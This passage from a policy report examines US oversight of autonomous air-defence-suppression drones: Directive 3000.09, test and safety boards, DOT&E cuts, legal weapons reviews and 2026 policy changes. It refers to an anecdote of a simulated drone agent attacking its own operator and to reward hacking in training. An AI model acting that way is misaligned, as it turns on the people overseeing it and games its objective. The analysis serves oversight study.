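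The problem is particularly acute in the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD). A drone flies towards a missile site as bait, the site's radar locks on to it, and the drone fires at the radar. One could call this defending the drone, but a strict reader would reject that argument because the drone went there to provoke the radar and the aim of the mission was to attack the site. The radar is also equipment, but there may be five people in the cabin beside it. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published its own interpretation.

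The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. (Kinetic force means physical impact or explosion.)

### Four designs for a SEAD drone

The table applies these rules to four possible drones.

| Design | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only radars that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous weapon | None, if it has no autonomous mode |
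| Selects and strikes radars itself | Autonomous weapon | Twice, before formal development and before fielding |
| Selects radars itself but only jams them | Autonomous, with non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Probably none |
| Unarmed test aircraft, however autonomous | Outside the directive | None |

In the first design, the software may find, identify, track and rank radars, suggest them to the operator and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which of them to attack. A drone that needs the operator's consent to attack therefore counts as semi-autonomous. So do missiles that find their target only after launch, if crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the selected target. An anti-radiation missile fits this description well when fired at one known radar, but much less well when fired into a valley with three radars.

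A drone that uses approval by exception belongs in the second row because, under the directive, an operator's power to override a weapon doesn't stop it from being autonomous. The drone in Hamilton's story would have had to use approval by exception, so it would have been an autonomous weapon. A fielded version would have needed both approvals, a waiver, or a very broad interpretation of "defending".

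A weapon is also autonomous if its operator approves an area rather than specific targets. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but the definition excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target". A weapon permitted to attack any radar of a certain model inside a square is therefore autonomous, because the operator has approved only a type of target. By the same test, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft is semi-autonomous only if General White's "pilot-defined parameters" always include a target that a person has selected.

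Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and can detect and destroy radars, was arguably already autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Anduril's Altius drone seems to be one of the weapons that are semi-autonomous only because of policy. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The exemption depends on how people intend to use the weapon, which is hard for outsiders to check. The directive partly addresses this by requiring the review for any weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Commanders also need the senior officials' approval to modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. It is still unclear how the directive treats an autonomous capability that designers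 built but nobody officially intends to use.

The jamming drone is probably exempt, but that depends on the details. If it jams a radar so that other aircraft can pass, it seems to fit the exemption, though the general duties on testing and human judgement still apply. If it also passes the radar's position to an armed drone that fires without human approval, reviewers should treat the two as a single weapon, because together they select and strike targets. An attack that plants false data in the defenders' network may count as a cyberspace capability, which the directive excludes entirely.

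The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, even if an AI agent does all the flying. This exclusion seems to apply to the X-62A, which carried only simulated weapons in its dogfights. Once engineers begin testing the same software as part of an armed drone, the directive applies to that weapon.

### Where simulation research falls

The directive covers the design, development and testing of weapons, but an agent that exists only in a simulator controls no weapon, so it is arguably not yet part of a weapon system. The first senior approval comes only before formal development. In major programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product. In other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review at the end of the equivalent phase.

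Horowitz said the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T", or science and technology. According to Breaking Defense, that category includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments, and in 2023 the outlet put even the Collaborative Combat Aircraft in it. RAND's SEAD agents and the AlphaDogfight contestants would clearly belong there too.

Jack Shanahan trusted the review to catch a fault like the one in Hamilton's story, but it could have done so only if the software had later become a weapon that required review. Until then, an agent could attack simulated operators for years without anyone having to tell a senior official.

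Live tests can also take place before the review. The definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so they don't need the second approval. According to Horowitz, an experimental drone in the science and technology phase wouldn't need the first approval either, so it could choose and strike a target on a range without either approval, though the range's safety rules would still apply.

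There is a good case for not reviewing early research. A training project may produce thousands of versions of an agent, nearly all of them useless, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't sensibly examine each one. Training in simulation also puts nobody in danger. But researchers settle much of what matters for safety at this stage, including what earns points, what the agent can attack and what happens when an operator refuses. None of the conditions listed for either approval mentions reward functions or training simulators. The closest is a general requirement that tests include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", and a review team that took this seriously would ask how the agent had learned.

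A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. The directive gives no measure of a substantial difference, so if engineers retrain an agent every two weeks, it is hard to tell which of the 26 versions a year need a new review. Every change after the initial operational tests still requires suitable retesting to check that critical safety features have not deteriorated.

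### Reviews held so far

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethal force, or some had received waivers.

Officials have disclosed much less since then. In August 2023 a senior defence official told a reporter that "we have started that process" and that the new version's rigour was being put into practice, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The official said the details were classified. A month later, a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon and did not say why. By June 2026, the Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" on the subject, according to DefenseScoop's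 *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

The 2023 remark suggests that at least one review had begun, though the official may just have meant that the new working group was operating. Outsiders don't know how many weapons have gone through review, whether any failed, or whether any were meant for suppressing air defences. The secrecy is understandable because a list of reviewed weapons would show an enemy what to prepare for. A yearly count of approvals and rejections would reveal far less, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to publish that either.

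### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tried to set a stricter limit than the directive does. It refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those conditions on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The organisation, which campaigns against such weapons, took the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

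The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide whether the company's models could be used in fully autonomous weapons. The directive lets the Pentagon field such a weapon once its senior officials approve, but Anthropic's condition would have kept its models out of the weapon even then. People who think the company's limit is wise may still doubt that a supplier should be able to overrule elected governments on how to fight. The results of the Pentagon's review are secret, so those who trust it have little evidence to cite.

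### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, required the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year.

The memorandum doesn't specify what should change. The new text has to respect the chain of command and fit four general policies. The first is to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The second is to make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested. The other two concern the use of commercial technology and accountability for citizens' rights. A drafter could cite the first policy to shorten the senior review or the second to keep it.

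The memorandum defines "controllable" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition doesn't require a human to approve each attack beforehand, because monitoring and correction would be possible under approval by exception. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so outsiders may never see some of the rules.

The memorandum also addresses the issue behind the Anthropic dispute, without naming the company. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, subject to exceptions of up to a year.

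Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued that weakening the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He added that American forces depend on allies for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and could lose both after an accident. An enemy therefore has a motive to cause one, for instance by placing a transmitter that imitates a missile radar next to a hospital in an allied country.

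Gallego asked six questions, with answers due by 26 June. They included how the new text would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. His letter lists risks and cites no accident with such a weapon, but it was reasonable to ask before the rewrite.

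The administration wants to revise the directive mainly to speed up the adoption of AI. In the memorandum, it blames earlier governments for bureaucracy that slowed adoption while rivals went ahead with little regard for human oversight. Hegseth had made the same argument in a January speech quoted by KJZZ, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Neither the memorandum nor the quoted remarks contain an example of a weapon that the directive delayed. No weapon had needed the senior review by 2019, so the review can't have delayed any before then.

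The definitions are also unclear about targets that move after an operator selects them. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. This problem would arise constantly in SEAD, because missile crews move to survive. If an operator selects a battery of one radar and four launchers, and the drone finds a similar radar 3 km away, that radar may be the one selected or may belong to a neighbouring unit. A revised policy could require new approval once the drone has lost track of the target, or set a distance and time beyond which the original approval lapses.

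Just Security also warns that the directive treats each weapon separately, while newer designs divide the work across a network. One program may find the targets, another choose among them and a third assign the drones. Each drone would then attack only the target it was assigned, so it might pass for semi-autonomous even though no person had selected any target. The present wording should prevent this because it requires an operator to select the targets, but a clearer rule for networks would be harder to dispute.

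The September deadline passed without any public sign of a new directive. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a text that it hasn't released. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo setting out plans for a new headquarters for the military's drone efforts. The headquarters is supposed to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 and have some of the powers of a military service, including over acquisition. The 2023 directive makes the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for designing weapons safely, testing them and submitting them for review. Unless a new version extends these duties to the new headquarters, the headquarters could buy autonomous weapons without being clearly responsible for submitting them for review.

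### What Congress gets to know

The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers have responded with reporting requirements, which the Congressional Research Service lists. The defence act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

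The act for 2026 added a requirement to report waivers. The Pentagon has 30 days after issuing one to give Congress its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. If the deputy secretary waived the review for air-defence suppression drones on the first day of a war, the drones might destroy most of their targets before Congress heard of the waiver.

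These reports should give a few members of Congress information the public can't get, including whether the Pentagon has approved any autonomous weapon. They don't let Congress block an approval, and they don't stop the Pentagon from changing the directive.

A bill for 2027 would go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump's memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework that stresses human judgement and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Officials could not drop those rules by reissuing the directive. The bill doesn't define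 human judgement in detail, so even if it became law, the Pentagon would still decide how much of it a drone attacking a radar needs.

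## Who checks the tests

In its senior review, the Pentagon judges whole weapons. Other people check the individual tests, from the programme's own engineers to a Pentagon office that reports to Congress.

### The programme's own testers

A test starts with a written plan. The US Air Force flies its CCA prototypes at Edwards Air Force Base, whose *412 TW Test Plans* (2016) requires each plan to set out the objectives, test techniques, test points, measurements, method of analysis and anything that might keep the test from fully succeeding. As an invented example, a plan for a SEAD drone might set out to measure how quickly the drone cancels an attack after a refusal, with test points at three distances from the operator and two levels of jamming.

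The project's chief engineer decides when the plan is ready for outside review, and so can hold back a weak one. Four people sign the safety plan: its author, a test safety officer, the project pilot or engineer, and the head of the unit.

These people know the software best, and they can look through training runs that no board will see. But they work to the programme's schedule and have the most to lose from a failed test. The Air Force therefore has others check their plans.

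### The technical and safety boards

The Air Force Test Center, founded in 1951, oversees flight testing at Edwards and Eglin. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists unacceptable accident rates among the reasons the center was founded.

At Edwards, a technical review board judges whether a project team can answer its question with the test it has planned. The board's members are experienced engineers and operators from outside the project, and they get the plan at least five working days before they meet. They can rate the plan adequate, adequate with certain changes, or inadequate. For example, if the team planned to test a refusal only five times, a statistician could point out that five successes are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. The team may turn down a recommendation if it records its reasons.

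A safety review board looks for ways the test could hurt people or damage equipment. Under the rules of the Air Force Test Center (2022), the board examines the hazards and precautions the test team has listed and can change the team's risk rating. An official called the test execution authority then accepts or rejects the remaining risk, and riskier tests go to more senior officials. Testing can't begin until both reviews are complete and the whole package is approved.

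The safety board's job is to prevent accidents during the test. A drone that flew perfectly but picked a hospital as its simulated target would endanger nobody on the range, so the board could reasonably approve the flight. The technical board would have reason to examine the choice of target only if target selection was among the plan's objectives.

### Range safety

Range safety officers protect people on and around the range. They normally need to know where the aircraft will fly, how it could fail, and how its flight termination system works. They can refuse a flight, restrict it, or end it in the air.

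Suppose a drone is flying at 250 metres per second at a height of 10,000 metres when an officer cuts its engine and locks its controls so that it falls. Ignoring air resistance, it travels about 11 km forwards in the 45 seconds it takes to reach the ground. If the officer needs three seconds to decide, the drone covers another 750 metres. A drone heading towards the boundary therefore has to stay about 12 km inside it. The calculation doesn't depend on how the software chooses its actions, so it is a good check on software that nobody fully understands.

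### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers use developmental testing to check whether the system meets its specification and to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Operational testing comes later, with ordinary crews using the weapon.

The under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental test strategy for the largest programmes that the office oversees. For the rest, the under secretary only advises the official who decides whether each programme continues, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

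Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge their weapons. The director is a civilian confirmed by the Senate. The services' own test agencies, such as AFOTEC, run the operational tests, but the director must first approve the test plans for major programmes and any others the director chooses to oversee. By law, a major programme can't move beyond low-rate production until it has finished its initial operational tests and the director has reported on them to the defense secretary and Congress. The director can publish an unfavourable report but can't cancel a weapon.

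### Which checks reach a pure simulation

| Check | What it examines | What it can refuse | When | Does it reach a simulation-only experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme's testers | Draft plans and all results | A plan that isn't ready | Throughout | Yes |
| Technical review board | Test plan and method of analysis | It can call the plan inadequate | Before ground or flight tests | Possibly, if a test wing's staff or equipment take part |
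| Safety review | Hazards and precautions | The remaining risk | Before ground or flight tests | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Range safety | Flight area, possible failures, termination system | The flight | Before and during flight | No |
| Developmental test oversight | Test strategy | The strategy, in the largest programmes | From early development | Only as part of an acquisition programme |
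| DOT&E | Operational test plans | The plan | Before operational tests | Only if the results count as operational test evidence |

The Test Center's rules define a test as a ground or flight activity to gather information. A test is subject to review if it uses certain assets, including the Center's staff, equipment or facilities. Read literally, the rules could cover training an agent on a test wing's computers. The local safety office settles any dispute about whether an activity counts.

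The rules are looser elsewhere. The Air Force Research Laboratory has an instruction on reviewing indoor laboratory tests, but its examples are chemistry laboratories, laser tests and clean rooms. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers systems and services that the Pentagon acquires, so it would not cover the SEAD agents that RAND trained for a study.

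If a contractor had run the test in Hamilton's story entirely on its own computers, probably none of these outside boards would have had to approve it or keep a record of it. The lack of published review paperwork is therefore only weak evidence that the simulation never took place.

### What the guidance says about AI

Section 3 of the autonomous weapons directive applies regardless of how the Pentagon buys a weapon or whether its central testing offices oversee the programme. Senior officials look for realistic testing and quick reprogramming before fielding a weapon. The Pentagon also requires repeated checks that the weapon can withstand cyberattack.

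The operational testing manual says testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, including unfamiliar cases and misleading inputs. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 80%, and score them all on the same 50 scenarios. The best version will typically score about 90% by luck alone, so reporting that score would overstate its ability by about ten points. Testing that version on new scenarios would give an unbiased estimate.

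The manual also requires testers to measure how well operators can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. In a SEAD test, they could have the drone nominate a decoy as a target and see whether the operator notices.

However, the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning", or to generative AI, because test procedures for them aren't mature enough. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. A drone might use supervised learning to recognise radars in images and reinforcement learning to decide how to approach them. The manual would give testers detailed procedures for the recognition software but none for the software that chooses the approach. The weapon as a whole would still need testing under the directive.

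The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) calls detecting "reward hacking", its term for specification gaming, a key task for developmental testers. It gives the example of an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. It recommends looking for the problem early but leaves a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to a later edition.

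The February guidebook also explains why ordinary test methods can mislead. Testers usually try selected conditions and assume performance changes smoothly between them. If a conventional missile works at 20 km and 40 km, it will probably work at 30 km. A learned program that works at both distances may still fail at 30 km for no obvious reason. The guidebook therefore recommends tools that search for failures by using each result to choose the next test. These tools need a simulator accredited for the purpose.

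One of its examples is an AI-enabled combat aircraft that has to get through air defences and destroy its targets, a mission close to suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD). Testers of such a system must also establish that a person or a monitoring program can stop harmful behaviour.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often untestable or poorly defined. It says much of the responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when no human is continuously in control. It recommends methods including run-time assurance and instruments that record how the software reached a decision. But the guidebook is, in its own words, "not a directive", so a programme can ignore its advice.

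### Retesting after retraining

Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, the directive requires testers to identify any new "operating states" that a later change creates. A SEAD drone might have states for searching, tracking, waiting for approval, attacking and returning. If an update let it move straight from tracking to attacking, DOT&E could order new operational tests of the whole system. This requirement works well for software with clearly separated states. A neural network may have none, in which case someone has to decide which differences in its behaviour matter.

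The operational manual requires test plans to explain when, how and how often developers train each model, including during a test, and which earlier tests will be repeated. Repeating tests is sensible even when the training data stays the same, because retraining on it can produce a different model. The February guidebook adds that test teams and equipment must remain available after a weapon enters service.

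The review rules at Edwards fit retraining less well. Under them, a team can make a minor change, such as adding test points close to those already approved, without a new technical review. But a retrained agent may behave differently at every existing point, so a careful team would treat retraining as a major change, at least until repeat tests showed otherwise. The chief engineer has to consult the technical reviewers about whether a change is minor or major.

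Convening a new board for every version would be slow. If engineers retrained the agent every two weeks, the five days' notice for a board meeting would take up half of the ten working days between versions. Freezing one version for flight while engineers keep improving another in simulation is more practical. The new version would have to repeat the important tests, especially those on refusals and lost links, before it replaced the old one.

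### When operators are research subjects

Tests of human approval can also require a human-research review. DoD Instruction 3216.02, the Pentagon's policy on human research, applies when a study is designed to produce general knowledge and researchers collect information about living people by interacting with them. If researchers ask 24 operators to approve simulated strikes to learn how workload affects mistakes, the operators are research subjects. A pilot who supervises an agent while engineers measure the aircraft's turn normally isn't a research subject, because the engineers are studying the aircraft. Operators simulated in software are never research subjects, because they aren't living people.

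Before researchers recruit anyone, an institutional review board or another authorised official decides whether the study needs full review or is exempt. The board looks at privacy, informed consent and risks to participants, and can demand changes or refuse the study. Consent needs particular care in the military because a volunteer may find it hard to say no to a superior.

This review may become more common, since the operational manual calls for mental and physical measurements of operators. But it protects the participants and does not assess the weapon, so a board could properly approve a safe, voluntary study of a drone that would attack the wrong targets in war.

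### Findings from outside the Air Force

The 2023 National Academies study found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. It recommended putting a senior officer or civilian in charge of this testing. The committee relied on briefings, documents and its members' expertise, so its report is good evidence about how the Air Force was organised but much weaker evidence about the quality of any particular test.

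The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found a similar gap in June 2023, reporting that the Pentagon had issued no AI-specific guidance for acquiring major weapons that contain AI. GAO interviewed 13 companies about how they buy AI and compared their experience with the Pentagon's documents. The February guidebook cites this finding and concludes that test teams need contracts giving them access to training data and models. Companies may regard synthetic training data as valuable property and refuse to share it.

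Both findings predate the 2024 manual and the 2025 guidebooks, whose guidance fills part of the gap. Practice may lag behind that guidance, as the GAO's October 2026 survey of AI projects suggested.

### The cut to DOT&E

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He also wrote that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee important programmes.

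The cut left the director's legal duties in place, and the office still published an annual report for 2025, with the detailed criticism of the F-35's simulator described earlier. That is some evidence that the office can still do its job, though it is hard to tell from one report how many test plans its staff can examine closely. The timing was bad for AI, because the office lost half its staff less than six months after it issued its AI manual in December 2024. It had promised to add reinforcement learning to the manual later, but no edition covering it appears to be public.

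### The 2026 reorganisation

The Pentagon then reorganised its work on drones. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported at the start of July that Hegseth had ordered the appointment of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who would answer directly to senior leaders. On 30 September, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to set up a drone headquarters called the Autonomous Warfare Command. The project is led by Owen West, who took leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

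According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the portfolio manager is the key office for developmental testing. A separate task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. The services would still spend most of the money. A Senate bill for 2027 would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing.

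Vincent reports that setting up the command requires authorisation from Congress, but the law firm thinks the president could create it under existing law, though some of its planned powers over budgets and buying may need new legislation. The project's leaders were due to discuss those powers with lawmakers by the end of December 2026. Their memo says that if Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

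In a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. They also promised not to declare systems ready "on paper". The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing.

These plans don't abolish DOT&E's authority over major programmes. The bigger risk is with cheap drones, whose programmes may be too small to count as major. If DOT&E doesn't choose to oversee them, the task force that trains with the drones and sends them into action could also be the main judge of whether they are ready.

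### Speed and independence

In a war, slow testing can lead to more deaths. In an invented example, an air force loses two crewed aircraft a month on SEAD missions. If a new drone would prevent half of those losses, six extra months of testing would mean losing six more aircraft and perhaps their crews. In peacetime the same delay does far less harm, though it could leave an air force less prepared if war broke out.

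But a fault that makes the drone shoot down one friendly aircraft per 1,000 sorties would cancel the whole benefit if the drone flew 1,000 sorties a month. Skipping the tests makes much more sense when users will quickly notice a fault and engineers can easily fix it than when the fault is rare and kills people the first time it appears.

Combat is a realistic test, but records of the results are poor. Commanders can count destroyed radars fairly easily, but they may never learn that a drone hit the wrong building deep in enemy territory. A drone could therefore have a good combat record partly because nobody saw its mistakes. Competitions have a similar weakness if the organisers score only speed and targets destroyed.

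Independent testing also doesn't have to cause delay. Independence depends on who judges the results, so testers can start work while engineers are still training the agent. In 2024, DOT&E was already investing in automated tools to shorten testing, though it insisted on live data to check the digital models. Jin and Kapusta (2025), in a paper from the Pentagon and the research organisation MITRE, propose a way to field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. Testers who join early may become attached to the design they helped to improve, so somebody else should make the final judgement.

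Independent testing has not always delayed weapons. The US military was flying hundreds of F-35s before the aircraft finished its initial operational tests. Independent testing does not guarantee safety either, since DOT&E had existed for 20 years by the time of the Patriot losses in 2003. The strong case for faster testing supports automated tests, earlier access and more testers, but gives little support to halving the independent office or letting the organisation that wants a drone in service decide by itself whether the drone is ready.

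## Legal review, other countries' rules and international talks

Before an air force fields a new weapon, even one that has performed well in tests, a lawyer has to decide whether its crews could use it lawfully. For a drone flown by machine-learning software, much of the evidence for this legal weapons review comes from simulated tests. The review is also one of the few checks on new weapons that a widely ratified treaty requires.

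### What the lawyers decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of the weapon, so it can begin before the Pentagon's senior review would. Training an agent to attack SAM sites as pure research may not count as studying a weapon. But if an air force plans to put that agent in a drone, the duty has probably begun, even while the drone exists only in a simulator.

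The reviewer considers the weapon's expected use. The main questions are whether any treaty bans this kind of weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. The last question is the hardest for a SEAD drone. Approval can be conditional, so a reviewer might allow attacks on radars in open country but forbid the drone's use within 10 km of a civilian airport. Commanders must still judge every attack under the law of war (international humanitarian law).

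Under Article 36, the state that wants the weapon conducts the review itself and doesn't have to publish the result. Only a minority of the treaty's parties have publicly described a standing procedure for these reviews.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and Air Force lawyers review that service's weapons. These reviews cover much the same questions as those under the protocol, but the requirement is Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. For weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 adds a preliminary legal review before formal development.

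Some of the evidence for a legal review comes from tests that engineers would run anyway. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* reports that one delegation at an earlier round of UN talks described legal assessment as part of buying a weapon, giving the example of performance tests on a radar that locates enemy mortars. Lawyers can use such tests if someone has designed them to answer legal questions.

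### What a reviewer needs from simulated tests

An average error rate is of little use to a lawyer, because the number of wrong attacks depends on where the drone flies. Suppose its software recognises 98% of SAM radars and mistakes 1% of civilian radars for them (these numbers are invented). Over a desert with five SAM radars and five civilian ones, it would nominate an average of 4.9 SAM radars and 0.05 civilian ones as targets, so about 1% of its nominations would be wrong. Near a port with five SAM radars and 50 civilian ones, about 9% would be wrong. A lawyer might reasonably allow the first use and refuse the second.

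An operator can lower the error rate. If the operator near the port rejects four in five of the wrong nominations and one in 50 of the correct ones, about 2% of the attacks will be on civilian radars. But under approval by exception, the operator can't reject nominations when the enemy jams the link, and the figure returns to 9%. A test report that counts the operator's rejections should therefore give results with and without a working link.

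The law prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm and requires feasible precautions, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. The reviewer therefore needs to know what each error would do, as well as how often errors occur. A mistaken strike on a ferry's radar, for example, is much more likely to kill civilians than one on an unstaffed weather radar.

The lawyer can turn some gaps in testing into limits on use. If nobody tested the drone near a port, for example, the approval can exclude ports until somebody does. This is harder with an unknown fault in the simulator, because the lawyer doesn't know which situations to exclude.

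The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has written a field manual to help governments apply the law. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the manual contains realistic scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, with questions to guide a legal analysis. Test teams could also build these scenarios into a simulator as test cases, but no air force appears to have published results from doing so.

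### Software that changes after the review

A legal review covers the version of the weapon that the lawyer examined. Retraining the agent may change its behaviour in ways that matter legally, even when its average performance improves. For example, an update might cut the overall error rate from 2% to 1.5% while raising the error rate for harbour radars from 1% to 6%. Engineers could accurately describe that update as an improvement, but it would matter to a lawyer who had approved the drone for use near harbours.

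GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), calls for a review of any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. At the group's session in early September 2026, Russia asked to delete the equivalent passage because it thought the ordinary duty of legal review already covered it. Pakistan wanted to keep it, saying that reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Both positions appear in an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

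Pakistan had the better argument, because an engineer who reads only that new weapons need a review could easily conclude that a retrained network in an old drone doesn't need one. But the passage still has to say how large a change requires a review, and the delegates disagreed about that too. Mexico shared Belgium's concern about the word "substantial", according to a United Nations transcript. The chair later chose "material", which he considered less ambiguous, though it would hardly be clearer to a programmer deciding whether a change needs legal review.

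A test team could solve this more precisely than a treaty could. The lawyer and the testers could agree on a fixed set of scenarios, including ones with harbours, hospitals and lost links, and an acceptable range for each result. Any new version with a result outside its range would go back to the lawyer. This wouldn't catch a change in behaviour that none of the scenarios tested, so the team would need to add scenarios whenever the drone got a new mission.

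Learning during a mission would make legal review nearly impossible, because the weapon that attacks would differ from the one the lawyer examined. Under the 2025 draft, states should ensure that the system can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through "real-time machine learning". Freezing the agent before flight, as testers usually do, is an easy way to comply.

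### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should be complete within 10 days of reviewers receiving the required information. Systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, won't face extensive review.

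The memorandum doesn't cover strike drones, so it sets no deadline for reviewing one meant for air-defence suppression. Where its 10-day limit applies, the period starts only once the lawyers have the information, so a programme could still spend a year on tests beforehand. Ten days may be ample time to review a jammer that differs little from one already in service.

The other rules create more pressure to approve systems than the deadline. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign a written explanation, which goes to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. ExecutiveGov's summary mentions no similar requirement for approvals. If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while others finish the paperwork.

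A similar deadline for learned strike software would be much riskier. If engineers retrained the agent often, the lawyers would probably rely on the programme's own summary of the changes.

### Britain and Australia

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. In November 2024, its Ministry of Defence also published JSP 936, an internal directive on dependable AI. The directive makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry and requires teams to manage ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, including through testing. It binds the ministry's staff but isn't a law that outsiders could enforce.

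The RAF already has a drone for part of the SEAD mission. StormShroud, which it announced in May 2025, is a small Tekever AR3 aircraft carrying Leonardo's BriteStorm jammer. It disrupts enemy radars so that Typhoon and F-35 fighters can get past them, and carries no explosive weapon. Its worst software error would therefore usually do less harm than a missile strike on the wrong building, though jamming a civilian air-traffic radar could still endanger people. The public announcements don't specify how autonomous StormShroud is, and no test results or legal review appear to be public.

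In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia described its approach as a "system of control". It applies controls at successive stages of a weapon's life, from design, testing and legal review to training, the limits set for a mission, and evaluation afterwards. On this view, somebody who removes the friendly operator from the list of possible targets in training exercises human control, as does the person who fires the weapon.

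Control at each stage suits learned software well, because many of the important decisions come early. But people at one stage may assume those at another will catch a fault. Designers may expect the operator to refuse bad targets, while the operator assumes the software has already excluded them. Australia's MQ-28 has fired a missile with an operator's authorisation, but the government doesn't appear to have published how each stage of control applied to that test.

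### Sweden, Germany and China

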